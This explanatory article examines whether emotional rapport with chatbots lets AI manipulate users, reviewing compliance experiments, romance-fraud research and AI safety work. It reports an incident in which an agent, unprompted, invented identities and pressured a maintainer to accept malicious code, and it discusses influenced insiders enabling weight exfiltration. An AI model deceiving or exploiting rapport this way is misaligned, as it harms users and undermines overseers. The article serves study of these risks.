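# Emotional rapport as a channel for AI manipulation of users

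## Rapport, compliance and manipulation: what the terms mean and why the link matters

Emotional rapport is a feeling of mutual attention, warmth and ease between two parties. People tend to agree more readily to requests from those they like and feel close to, which is why good salespeople and confidence tricksters both start by being friendly. AI chatbots can now hold warm, attentive conversations with one person for weeks. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether a user's sense of rapport with a model lets the model, or whoever controls it, influence the user against their own interests.

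Take a woman who has talked to a chatbot most evenings for six weeks. It asks about her day, remembers her sister's name and tells her that it looks forward to their talks. One evening it asks her to install an app on her phone. She has no need of the app and has never heard of the company behind it, but she installs it. (The experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had much this shape, with seven days of chat and a harmless app.)

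Liking, rapport, intimacy and attachment may each have developed over those six weeks, though everyday speech often doesn't distinguish them. Liking is a favourable feeling towards someone. It can arise in minutes, and she may have liked the chatbot on the first evening. Rapport also requires a sense that attention and ease are mutual. With a chatbot, only her side is certain, so the word here also covers a user's sense of rapport. Intimacy is closeness that two parties build over time through repeated self-disclosure and responses that show understanding. Attachment is a bond that shows in distress at separation and a wish to return, so she would find out how attached she was if the service shut down.

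Liking and attachment can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had UK adults talk to AI models for four weeks. Some of the models were relationship-seeking, meaning they invited users to treat them as social partners, for instance by claiming feelings or disclosing things about themselves. Users found these models more appealing than the others at first, but over the month that advantage shrank while users' sadness at the end of conversations grew.

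Trust is also a separate concept, commonly defined as the "willingness to depend" on another party even though it may turn out badly. Someone can trust a bank without feeling any warmth toward it, or be very fond of a friend they would never lend money to.

The woman complied, meaning that she did what another party asked. Her compliance also counts as persuasion, which is a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour brought about by communication. But people can comply without changing their beliefs, and she may still think the app is useless. This distinction matters for reading the research because many experiments on AI influence have measured what people believe after a conversation and never asked them to do anything.

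### When influence through rapport is manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about a decision. This definition follows *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts.

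In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) point out that people may listen better to sound arguments from someone they feel at ease with, but that the same ease can lead them to accept bad ones. They see an added hazard with AI because, in their view, AI systems have no mental states, emotions or bonds, so a system that seeks rapport always risks deceiving users into thinking it does. Most of this point holds even if one disputes the premise, because a model trained to tell users that it missed them will say so whether or not it is true.

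Philosophers have found charm hard to classify. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts charming someone into wanting to please you first in a list of ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, but charm fits the standard theories badly. One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason, but a charmed person still deliberates. Another treats manipulation as trickery, but charm need not involve any falsehood. A third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which describes charm only when refusing would mean losing something, such as the other party's good opinion. Calling every non-rational influence manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone minds.

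One workable way to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation is by the part closeness plays in the decision. There is nothing wrong with warmth that leads a user to consider reasons that prove sound. Relying on an adviser who has often been right is also reasonable, even without checking each piece of advice. The problem arises when warmth replaces reasons, as when the woman installs the app to please the chatbot, because refusing would feel unkind, or because she mistakes a sales script for a friend's suggestion.

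Most definitions add that the manipulator acts deliberately, and it is unclear what that means for a language model. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulator influences people while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. A model that became charming in training because charm earned good ratings could meet that description without having any plan.

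El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm lies in the influence itself, when it bypasses or overrides the person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs when someone ends up worse off as a result. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose a doctor's warmth puts a patient at ease, and the patient asks about side effects, follows the explanation and takes the medicine because it makes sense to do so. Neither the process nor the outcome is harmful. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a more troubling case, in which the patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug because refusing would upset the doctor and agreeing should improve their relationship. They call this manipulation. The process is bad even though the patient may well recover. Massimo Renzo's more recent theory explicitly covers such cases, in which someone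 does the right thing for the wrong reason.

The friendly salesperson is harder to classify, and her behavior is probably closest to what most chatbots do. If she is honest about the car's faults and the buyer would have chosen it anyway, her friendliness did no harm. If the buyer signs because leaving after an hour of coffee and conversation would feel rude, there is some process harm, and whether there is also outcome harm depends on the car. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain both.

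Both harms are clear in the fraudster's case. He invents a person, lets the victim grow fond of that person, and then asks for money. Even a victim who becomes suspicious in time and pays nothing has spent months reasoning from a false belief that the fraudster gave them.

In the reverse of the doctor's case, a person follows honest advice to cook a child a nutritious meal and causes an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen. Because either kind of harm can occur without the other, process and outcome need separate measurements. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity (how often a model uses manipulative behaviour) as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to the model) as a proxy for outcome harm. In their studies, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Lawmakers have so far leaned towards outcomes. The EU's AI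 Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### From warmth to harm, link by link

The worry about the woman and her app is a chain of three causal claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour → felt rapport | Users feel closer to a model because of how it behaves, for example because it claims to have feelings | Random assignment of users to warmer and cooler versions, then a questionnaire on rapport |
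| Felt rapport → compliance | The same request succeeds more often once the user feels close | Random assignment, then an identical request to everyone and a count of who acts on it |
| Compliance → harm | People who comply end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, or leave others worse off | Records of losses, with a comparison to people who never received the request |

The last link, to harm, needs a standard of comparison. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the user's situation with a world without the AI companion and with one in which its makers designed it more responsibly. Users are harmed if they are worse off than they would be in either world. Researchers can't test this link directly, because it would be unethical to talk volunteers into real losses. Experiments are therefore limited to harmless apps and small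 sums, and evidence on serious harm has to come from fraud cases, chat logs and court records.

The middle link is the one on which the rest of the argument hangs. Its size is the rapport effect:

**rapport effect = P(comply | rapport) − P(comply | no rapport)**

Here P(comply | rapport) is the share of people who do what the chatbot asks after rapport has grown, and the second term is the share who do so without rapport. The request and the arguments must be the same in both groups. After six weeks, for example, a chatbot knows that the woman sleeps badly and can tell her that the app will help. If this persuades her, it may be because the argument is more relevant to her, and rapport may have had no added effect.

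Users who feel close to a chatbot may comply with its requests more often even when rapport has no effect, because something else, such as loneliness, can make both closeness and compliance more likely. In an invented example, 1,000 users get the same request, and half of them are lonely. Lonely users comply 40% of the time and the others 10%, however close they feel to the chatbot, so the rapport effect is zero. But 400 of the 500 lonely users grow close to the chatbot, compared with 100 of the other 500. Among the close users, 160 lonely users and 10 others comply, which is 170 of 500, or 34%. Among the distant users, 40 lonely users and 40 others comply, which is 80 of 500, or 16%. A survey that asked users how close they felt and compared the two groups would find a gap of 18 percentage points, all of it due to loneliness.

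The same difficulty affects most observational work on companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that isolated people may be more likely to seek out intensive companionship, so the chatbot may not be the cause of poor well-being among heavy users. Causation can also run backwards, since someone who takes a chatbot's advice and likes the result may feel closer to it afterwards. And people whom the chatbot irritates leave early, so those who remain in week six may have been agreeable from the start.

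Random assignment deals with most of this, but an experimenter can assign only the chatbot's manner, not what users feel. A warmer chatbot may also write longer or simpler answers, which could themselves persuade users. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan et al., 2026), answer length and readability changed along with warmth, and the analysis could not separate their effects. A convincing test would vary the chatbot's manner in earlier conversations, measure how close users came to feel to it, and then make the same request of everyone in the same words.

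### Why the question belongs to catastrophic risk

An unwanted app is a small matter, but AI safety researchers care about rapport because it could influence the people who guard things such as software repositories, payment systems, laboratories and the servers that hold AI models.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, Gausen (2025) argues that a person influenced by an AI system can be the "weak link" in other dangers. She names two such dangers, the exfiltration of a model's weights (copying the numbers that make up the model out of its developer's control) and the wider loss of human control over AI. A model that cannot get past a security barrier itself may be able to ask someone with access to let it through. That person may lose nothing while other people are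 harmed, so an account of harm that looks only at the user would miss the damage.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first half of this path. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber-security challenge that the institute ran 122 times on several models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In the most serious run, an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. The agent used pressure and false identities on strangers over a few days, so the case is not evidence that rapport works. It does show that a model with a hard task may try to influence a person who stands in its way. It leaves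 open whether the maintainer would have refused a familiar assistant after a year of pleasant collaboration.

An attacker who needs only one insider does not need a high success rate if there are many insiders to ask. If 50 employees have access and each would independently grant an improper request with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If rapport raises the individual probability to 3%, that chance becomes 78%. These figures are on the high side, because real colleagues do not decide independently and a single one who reports the request could end the attempt. Even so, an effect too small for most experiments to detect could still matter a great deal.

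The other route is reach, since one model can talk to millions of people at once. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues took before their trial, a third of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily, mostly with general-purpose chatbots. If ten million people got the same request, a rapport effect of one percentage point would mean 100,000 more who complied. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that logins and identity checks can keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets. It also notes that for mass influence, the amount of exposure can matter more than how persuasive each message is. Attachment could therefore be dangerous even if it makes no single request more effective, because a user who comes back every evening hears more requests.

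AISI divides AI systems' ability to influence people into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Gausen defines deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user, and persuasion as directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking means producing output that encourages users to treat the model as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. AISI has studied each in separate trials, but Gausen expects them to occur together in practice. A system might lie to win a user over, or use rapport to persuade more effectively. The woman's case is an example of the latter. Gausen calls the understanding of the causal links "quite immature".

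### Does closeness add anything to a good argument?

Many writers expect AI companions to be more persuasive than ordinary models. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may increase its influence over what the user does, though they present their causal claims as hypotheses to test. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further, describing a "companionship attack vector" in which loneliness makes people easier to manipulate, and predicting systems with "super-human charisma" that seem more empathetic than almost any human. These arguments may be right, but they are based on how people behave with one another and where the technology is heading, not on any measured effect of rapport.

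There is, however, a good deal of evidence that AI persuades by supplying facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) started with a type of AI conversation known to weaken belief in conspiracy theories and removed one element at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. In one experiment, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. A single tailored message, with no exchange in which rapport could develop, lowered it by 11.8 points, and a chat about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4. In the other experiment, presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference, but telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments reduced the drop in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Yazan and colleagues also found that warmth on its own made an assistant less persuasive.

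This is a serious objection to the idea that closeness is the main source of AI's influence, but it bears less directly on the woman and her app. Costello and colleagues measured participants' beliefs after a single sitting with an unfamiliar AI, which made no request of them. Most of the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so they could have missed a modest contribution from warmth. Above all, the facts supported the model's arguments. A chatbot urging someone to install an app she does not need has hardly any facts to offer, so it would have to rely on the closeness built up over six weeks.

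## Experiments on liking and compliance between people

Social psychologists were studying how people respond to requests from those they like decades before anyone could ask the same about chatbots. In their usual experiment, which takes less than an hour, a student comes to a laboratory and meets a confederate, someone who works for the experimenter but poses as another student. The experimenter randomly assigns each student to a version of the meeting that makes the confederate either more or less likeable. The confederate then asks for a favour, which is the same in both versions. The difference between the two groups' rates of agreement therefore measures the effect of liking, a more exact term here than rapport because a few minutes leave little time for closeness.

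### A few minutes of contact

Burger and colleagues (2001) reported three experiments of this kind in *The effect of fleeting attraction on compliance to requests*. In the first, some participants chatted with a confederate for a few minutes, some sat quietly in the same room with the confederate, and the rest did neither. Both the chat and the silent company made people more likely to agree to the confederate's request. The effect of silent company is more surprising, because the confederate gave no reasons and did nothing for the participants. A second experiment found the same effect of silent company, and its results counted against the idea that contact had put people in a good mood and against priming, in which a recent experience brings related ideas to mind.

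In the third experiment, which the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes in *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction*, participants learned how similar they were to the person who would later ask the favour. They picked the 20 adjectives that described them best from a list of 50, then saw the choices of a supposed partner, which matched theirs on 3, 10 or 17 adjectives. On the way out they ran into the partner, who asked them to read an eight-page essay and write a page of comments. By Dean's account, 43% agreed after 3 matches, 60% after 10 and 77% after 17.

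If the group with 10 matches represents people without rapport, rapport raised compliance from 60% to 77%, or by 17 percentage points. Dean writes that compliance almost doubled, comparing the similar partner with the dissimilar one. Half of that 34-point gap arose because people were less willing than usual to help someone unlike them. The 17-point figure is the better guide to the woman and her app, because the alternative to a warm chatbot is an ordinary one rather than an unpleasant one.

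Burger's group followed this up in 2004 with more trivial similarities. When the confederate pretended to share the participant's birthday, agreement to the same kind of essay request rose from about 34% to about 62%. A shared fingerprint type also increased agreement, but only if the experimenter had said that 2% of people have it. Participants told that 80% have it were no more helpful than a control group, which suggests that people respond to similarities they think few others share.

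### Talking before asking

*Dialogue Involvement as a Social Influence Technique* (2001) reports a field experiment by the Polish researchers Rudak, Nawrat and Dolinski. A young woman asked 400 students on a campus for money for children with special needs. With half of them, she made the request in a monologue. With the others, she first asked a question or two, such as what they were studying and whether it was worth it, and listened to the answers. After the dialogue, 31% gave money, compared with 11% after the monologue. The encounters with dialogue lasted only about six seconds longer on average.

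This experiment grew out of a disagreement over what makes small talk effective. In 1994, Kelly Aune and Michael Basil had compared three ways of asking students for a charity donation, with 51 students in each group. A bare request succeeded with 10%. First asking how they felt raised this to 25%, and asking whether they studied at the university, then adding "me too", raised it to 47%. Aune and Basil attributed the effect to a sense of closeness. But students in the second and third groups had also answered a question before the request, unlike those in the first.

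Rudak and colleagues therefore varied the mention of a common bond and the exchange separately. Half of the students heard the woman refer to their shared life as students, and within each half, some had a real exchange with her and others did not. Averaged over the other conditions, 24% gave when she mentioned the bond and 18% when she did not, a gap that could easily be chance even with 200 people in each group. The exchange made a difference of 20 percentage points. Similarly, in a telephone experiment by Sébastien Meineri and Nicolas Guéguen (2011), callers who said they hoped they were not disturbing the person got more agreement to a survey only if they paused for a reply.

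A short chat before a request can increase compliance, but when the subject is important to the person, the effect depends on whether the requester agrees with them. Just after a flood in Wrocław, a researcher asked passers-by to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the local press. When he asked without chatting first, 20% agreed. A chat about the colour of the new phone booths raised this to about 36%, whether or not he shared the passer-by's opinion. After a chat about the flood clean-up, 43% agreed to the survey if he had taken the passer-by's side, but only 23% if he had disagreed. In a sales experiment by the same team, incense sellers who first asked passers-by whether men or women are more sensitive to smell, and why, sold to one person in five, compared with one in 17 for those who only pitched the product.

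Burger and Caldwell (2011) treat the dialogue effect as a case of people saying yes to anyone who acts like a friend. That is plausible, but dialogue could also increase compliance without any liking. Someone who has just answered a stranger's questions may find it awkward to break off when the stranger asks for something. Every chatbot conversation is a dialogue, even when the model is cold and businesslike, so if turn-taking itself makes people more compliant, a warm manner may add little.

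### Why liking might lead to a yes

The most influential explanation of why liking makes people agree to requests is that they follow a rule of thumb. In *The Science of Persuasion* (Scientific American, 2001), the psychologist Robert Cialdini lists liking among six tendencies that lead people to say yes. Burger and colleagues interpret their results to mean that people help friends without weighing each request, because helping friends is usually sensible, and may apply the same rule to a stranger who has only sat beside them for two minutes.

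An older theory doesn't rely on the shortcut. Lott and Lott (1972), in *The Power of Liking*, describe liked people as secondary reinforcers, meaning they have become rewarding through association with other rewards, as money has. Pleasing someone we like would then be rewarding in itself. Careful thought should weaken the effect of liking on compliance if people are following a rule of thumb, but it might not if they want to please.

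Similarity is the best-documented route to liking. In *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype* (2025), an experiment with more than 1,000 people, shared attitudes raised liking by 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011) found that familiarity also increases attraction between people who interact live. But people who like someone for sharing their views don't always go on to seek that person's friendship, as Philipp-Muller, Wallace and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate*. The researchers expected people to be more likely to do so when they hold the shared view with confidence.

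Of the ways people come to like each other, reciprocal self-disclosure most resembles six weeks of evening talks with an AI. *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness* (Aron et al., 1997) showed that it can make strangers feel close within a single session. The experiments measured closeness but did not test whether it made participants more likely to grant a request. The compliance experiments do include a request, but they give closeness little time to develop.

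Changing who makes the request can help tell these mechanisms apart. If contact merely puts people in a helpful mood, they should help the next stranger as readily as the person they have met, but if they are responding to a particular person, the effect should disappear when someone else asks. Burger and Richard Petty had tried such a switch in 1981 with the low-ball technique, in which the requester gets a yes on attractive terms and then withdraws them. They found that saying yes committed students to the person who asked more than to the task. An experimenter asked 20 students to take part in a study for course credit, and 13 agreed. When the same experimenter asked again without offering the credit, 11 of the 20 still said yes. In a second group of 20, 14 agreed at first, but only 3 did when a different experimenter made the second request, about the same as the 4 of 20 in a control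 group.

A street collection in Burger's 2004 series gave a similar result. People gave more for a sick girl when the collector's badge showed their own first name, but not when the girl shared their name. Both results support explanations based on the relationship with the requester. They can't show whether that relationship works through liking or a sense of obligation, the question researchers have pursued furthest.

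### Liking or a debt

A favour makes people like whoever does it and may also make them feel they owe something in return. Cialdini treats the duty to repay as a separate rule from liking. In his example, a charity mailing's success rate almost doubled, to 35%, when the envelope contained free address labels. Liking is an unlikely explanation there, because the labels came by post, without any personal contact. When someone does a favour in person, the effects of liking and obligation are much harder to separate.

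In Dennis Regan's classic 1971 experiment, a confederate gave some participants an unrequested soft drink before asking them for something. Regan varied both the favour and how likeable the confederate was. He measured liking but not obligation, and concluded that obligation must be responsible for the extra compliance after the favour because liking did not explain it.

Goei (2003) objects in *The Path from Favors to Compliance* that the remainder could equally be gratitude or a better mood. He describes gratitude as a pleasant feeling that makes people want to help, and obligation as an uncomfortable one that they want to get rid of. Goei, Lindsey and colleagues (2003) had measured liking and obligation together in 73 women in *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation*. The favour increased both, but only liking affected compliance.

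Goei's own experiment, with 160 students, was designed to make an effect of obligation as likely as possible. Participants lacked an exam booklet they needed. The confederate either took a spare one out of a bag or ran to a car about 200 yards away to get one and came back out of breath. Some participants also expected to work with the confederate again. Afterwards the confederate offered them raffle tickets at a dollar each. Those who had received the favour agreed to buy 1.25 tickets on average, compared with 0.68 among those who had not. The more grateful participants bought more, but neither feelings of obligation nor expecting to meet again made a detectable difference.

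The case for gratitude is weaker than it looks, because Goei could control who received a favour but not how grateful they felt. People who reported a lot of gratitude for a booklet may have been generous people who would have bought the tickets anyway. The favour also wasn't the only difference between the groups. Just before the confederate offered the tickets, those who had received the favour filled in a questionnaire about favours, which may have reminded them of it. The control group did not fill one in.

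Goei compared his result with three earlier ones, including one from an experiment by Franklin Boster and colleagues (1995). Another came from *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999), which tested whether people repay favours in private as well as in public and found signs of an internalised duty to do so. The figures are correlations (r), where 0 means the favour made no difference.

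| Experiment | People | Favour and compliance (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Boster and colleagues | 32 | 0.46 |
| Regan | 77 | 0.43 |
| Whatley and colleagues | 150 | 0.19 |
| Goei | 153 | 0.24 |

The average effect, weighted by sample size, is about 0.27. If half of the participants received a favour and half of all participants complied, that would be a gap of 27 percentage points in compliance between those who received a favour and those who didn't. But the two smallest experiments found the largest effects, which may be because small studies tend to be published only when their results are striking. An effect of about 0.2 is a safer guess.

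Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, varied liking and obligation separately, which is a more convincing approach. Her participants arrived at a room to find that their experiment had moved. A confederate posing as a helpful stranger led them to the new place and asked them to come back later to help shelve books. On the way, the confederate collided with a third person and either apologised kindly, swore at that person or said nothing. Of the 20 participants in each group, 15 came back after the apology and 8 after the silent collision.

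That is a gap of 35 percentage points, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 64 points. Rudeness didn't reduce compliance either, since 10 of 20 came back for the stranger who swore. Some participants had laughed at the insult, so they may not have disliked the stranger. In a second experiment with 60 people, Shaw tried to raise obligation by having the stranger complain about lost working time, or lower it by having the stranger welcome the break. 70% came back after each remark, compared with 45% when the stranger made neither.

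Shaw's third experiment combined liking and obligation. When the stranger had complained about lost time, 6 of 11 participants returned for the polite version and none of 11 for the rude one. When the stranger had welcomed the break, 4 of 11 returned for each version. Shaw concludes that liking works only together with obligation. However, the pattern nearly reverses in a variant that her table labels "message-second". There, 5 of 11 returned for the polite stranger and 1 of 11 for the rude one when the stranger had welcomed the break, compared with 4 and 5 after the complaint. Across all eight groups, 43% returned for the polite stranger and 23% for the rude one. This supports an effect of liking, but not Shaw's claim that it depends on obligation.

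On balance, warm feelings towards the helper are better supported than a sense of debt as an explanation for compliance, though nearly all the evidence comes from small samples. The difference would matter with chatbots, because a user who knows that a chatbot gives up nothing by helping has little reason to feel indebted but can still like it.

Attention may also work like a favour. In a 1997 experiment by Daniel Howard and colleagues, a professor either greeted students by name or claimed to have forgotten who they were, and then mentioned that there were cookies for sale. Even when students thought the professor would not see whether they paid, 64% of those he remembered bought cookies, against 25% of the others. Being forgotten by a professor is a small snub, so part of this gap must come from the snub making students less likely to buy, as with the dissimilar partner in the adjective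 study.

### Better liked but no more persuasive

The largest experiments on how people respond to a likeable conversation partner measured changes of opinion, not willingness to do favours, and found no benefit from being likeable. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), professional canvassers discussed unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States, in video conversations of about ten minutes. Many of the participants could be expected to disagree with the canvasser on the subject.

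Canvassers and scholars have long believed that people open up to someone who listens without judging. Earlier field experiments that combined such listening with personal stories reduced prejudice for months, but they did not show which element caused the reduction. To separate the two, Santoro and colleagues randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening. This produced four kinds of conversation, so the researchers could check whether the story worked better on people who had felt listened to.

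The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change was still there five weeks later. Listening to participants did not make the story more effective, though it did make them think harder about the subject. This result is unusually clear because listening demonstrably improved participants' opinion of the canvasser, and that improvement still did not carry over to their views on the subject.

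Demographic similarity did not reliably increase persuasion either. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight experiments with 6,139 people on abortion, immigration, transgender rights and hostility between parties. In a survey of academics and campaign staff, 80% had predicted that canvassers would be more persuasive with voters of their own race. In the canvassing experiments, a conversation moved opinions by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. Sharing the canvasser's race added 0.007 standard deviations, and an added effect larger than about 0.06 is unlikely given the data. Sharing the canvasser's gender made similarly little difference.

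Their explanation comes from dual-process theories of persuasion, which hold that people rely on cues such as the speaker's likeability mainly when they are not thinking hard. A conversation forces people to think because they have to answer. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that AI conversations weaken conspiracy beliefs through facts, but it is hard to reconcile with the results from Poland, where conversation seemed to make people less careful.

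The two sets of results are compatible if liking affects what people will do for someone more than what they believe. Reading an essay is a favour to the person who asks. A participant could like a canvasser very much and still feel no pull to change their mind about immigration, because doing so would not be a favour to the canvasser. If so, the listening experiment is good evidence against rapport as a way to change political opinions, but it provides little evidence about whether the woman will install the app. A decisive test would need to be as large and careful as the canvassing experiments and end with a request.

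### Strangers, minutes and small favours

Most participants in the compliance experiments were students, and nearly all were dealing with a stranger they had met minutes before, so the results may not apply to a relationship of weeks. Closeness might strengthen the effect, or the initial appeal might fade, as it did for users in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Friends may also comply for different reasons than strangers do. Goei reports that, in Boster's 1995 experiment, a sense of obligation could explain the effect of a favour between strangers but not between friends. None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of fraud, in which a fraudster may court one victim for months.

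The requests were small as well, and people should rely less on a rule of thumb as requests grow, because they have more reason to stop and think. Baron (1971), in *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction*, tested requests of different sizes on 60 undergraduate women. Half learned that a fellow student agreed with them on all 12 items of an attitude questionnaire and thought very well of them. The other half learned that she disagreed on all 12 and thought badly of them. While the experimenter was out of the room, the fellow student, who did not know which version the participant had received, asked for one of three favours. The smallest was to return a notebook to someone in the participant's dormitory. The next was to carry several heavy books a few blocks to the library. The largest was to return the books, borrow them again in the participant's name and keep them for a few days.

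Within the range tested, liking made a difference only for the larger requests. One likely reason is that most people will drop off a notebook for anyone, so liking can't increase compliance much. The experiment had only ten women for each combination of liking and request. It also compared a liked person with a disliked one, so it can't show how much more people comply with someone they like than with someone they feel neutral about. Baron measured only whether the women agreed to help, because the confederate took the books back before anyone had to carry them.

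These experiments tested nothing close to a request for someone's savings or for access to a secure system. Even Baron's largest favour was an errand. In Burger's adjective study, the odds of agreeing (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were about 2.2 times as high for the similar partner as for the neutral one. Suppose, for illustration, that liking always multiplies the odds by this much. Agreement to a request that 95% of people would grant anyway would rise by less than three percentage points, and agreement to one that only 1% would grant would rise to 2.2%.

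The rapport effect would therefore shrink in percentage points once nearly everyone refuses, even though rapport had more than doubled the number of people who agree. With 50 insiders to ask, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one agrees would rise from 39% to 67%. It is an open question whether liking has as strong an effect when the stakes are high, and people who think longer about a high-stakes request may well give liking less weight.

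Complying with a request can also harm someone else. Shaw describes an experiment by Boster, Thomas Fediuk and Michael Kotowski (2001) in which the confederate asked participants not to report cheating on an exam. Participants who had received a favour beforehand felt no obligation to comply, perhaps because the favour looked like a bribe in hindsight. This suggests that there are moral limits to what people will do to return a favour, at least a single small one from a near-stranger. The experiment did not test requests from close friends.

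## Romance fraud: what victims and scam workers report

In romance fraud, scammers build closeness with victims for weeks or months before asking for a large amount of money. The main evidence on closeness at such high stakes comes from victims and scam workers. Their accounts describe in detail how the fraud works, but they are much weaker evidence of how much closeness causes victims to pay, because there is no control group.

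### From the first message to the request for money

The fraud has two main versions. In the older one, an invented partner runs into a crisis, such as a medical emergency, and needs help. In the newer one, which researchers call romance-baiting and the press often calls "pig butchering", the partner claims to have made money from cryptocurrency and offers to teach the victim how to do the same. The victim then pays money into a fake trading platform.

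Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, compared ten earlier models of romance fraud and drew on 50 studies to build a fuller one. Its nine stages run from creating false profiles to an aftermath in which scammers may defraud the same person again. Scammers often return to earlier stages, depending on how the victim responds, so the order described here is only typical.

The scammer makes contact through a dating site, social media or a text message that seems to have reached the wrong person. At this stage the target only has to like the stranger enough to reply, so closeness matters little. The scammer soon suggests moving to a private messaging app, where the first site's safeguards don't apply. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the move also begins to isolate the victim.

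In the next and longest stage, the scammer becomes part of the victim's day, with messages in the morning, questions about meals and work, and a good night. The scammer mirrors the victim's interests and values and reveals an invented past a little at a time. This is the kind of self-disclosure that Aron and colleagues fitted into one session, spread over weeks. The victim comes to feel close to the scammer, who reveals nothing true and learns about the victim's savings, family and worries. The routine may also build attachment, because the victim comes to expect the messages and would miss them. Each message is harmless on its own, which is probably why the content filters that the same team tested missed this kind of fraud.

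In the crisis version, the first request is often small, such as a contribution to a plane ticket, because people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. In the investment version, the scammer may never ask for money, but instead wait for the victim to ask about investing. The first deposits appear to earn a profit, and scammers often let the victim withdraw some real money. Closeness may persuade victims to try the platform, but the apparent profits then give them a separate reason to pay in more. A victim who tries to withdraw a large sum must first pay invented taxes and fees.

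### What victims describe

Much of the research on victims goes back to the psychologist Monica Whitty. Her *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides the fraud into five stages, based on posts from an online support group, interviews with victims and an interview with an officer of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. The fraud starts with an attractive profile, and the scammer grooms the victim before asking for any money.

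For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people, some of whom had lost no money. Her model describes what kind of person becomes a victim, how criminals groom victims before mentioning money, and how they keep victims involved afterwards. She attributes victims' persistence partly to the near-win effect, in which gamblers who narrowly miss a prize keep playing. A victim may keep paying because the long-awaited meeting always seems one payment away.

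Whitty's interviewees made errors of judgement similar to those of people caught by other mass-marketing frauds. Many of those frauds involve no relationship, which suggests that romance is not the whole explanation. But a summary of interviews with 20 victims, republished on the SCARS Institute's website about scams, reports that the scammer's "unconditional positive regard" also drew them in. This psychotherapy term means accepting a person without judging them, which is something a fake lottery letter can't offer.

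In the interview research that *Romance Scams* summarizes, many victims called the scammer an "ideal partner" and felt free to disclose everything about themselves. Losing the relationship upset most of them more than losing the money. Most also found it hard to separate the criminal from the invented person even after they learned the truth. Victims in denial were vulnerable to a second wave of the fraud, which is good evidence of attachment.

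Victims' accounts are weaker evidence that attachment caused the payments, because people who have lost their savings may find it easier to say that love blinded them than that they hoped to get rich. Most of the women in the summary had previously been in a highly abusive relationship, but it is impossible to know whether this made them more vulnerable without interviews of similar women who had resisted a scammer.

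### Inside the scam compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Criminal syndicates house thousands of workers in these compounds, and many of the workers are victims of trafficking. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five scam victims, whom they found through a Chinese peer-support group.

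For the interviewees' safety, the team made no recordings and took notes during and immediately after each conversation. Two researchers then independently sorted a shared subset of the interviews into themes. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

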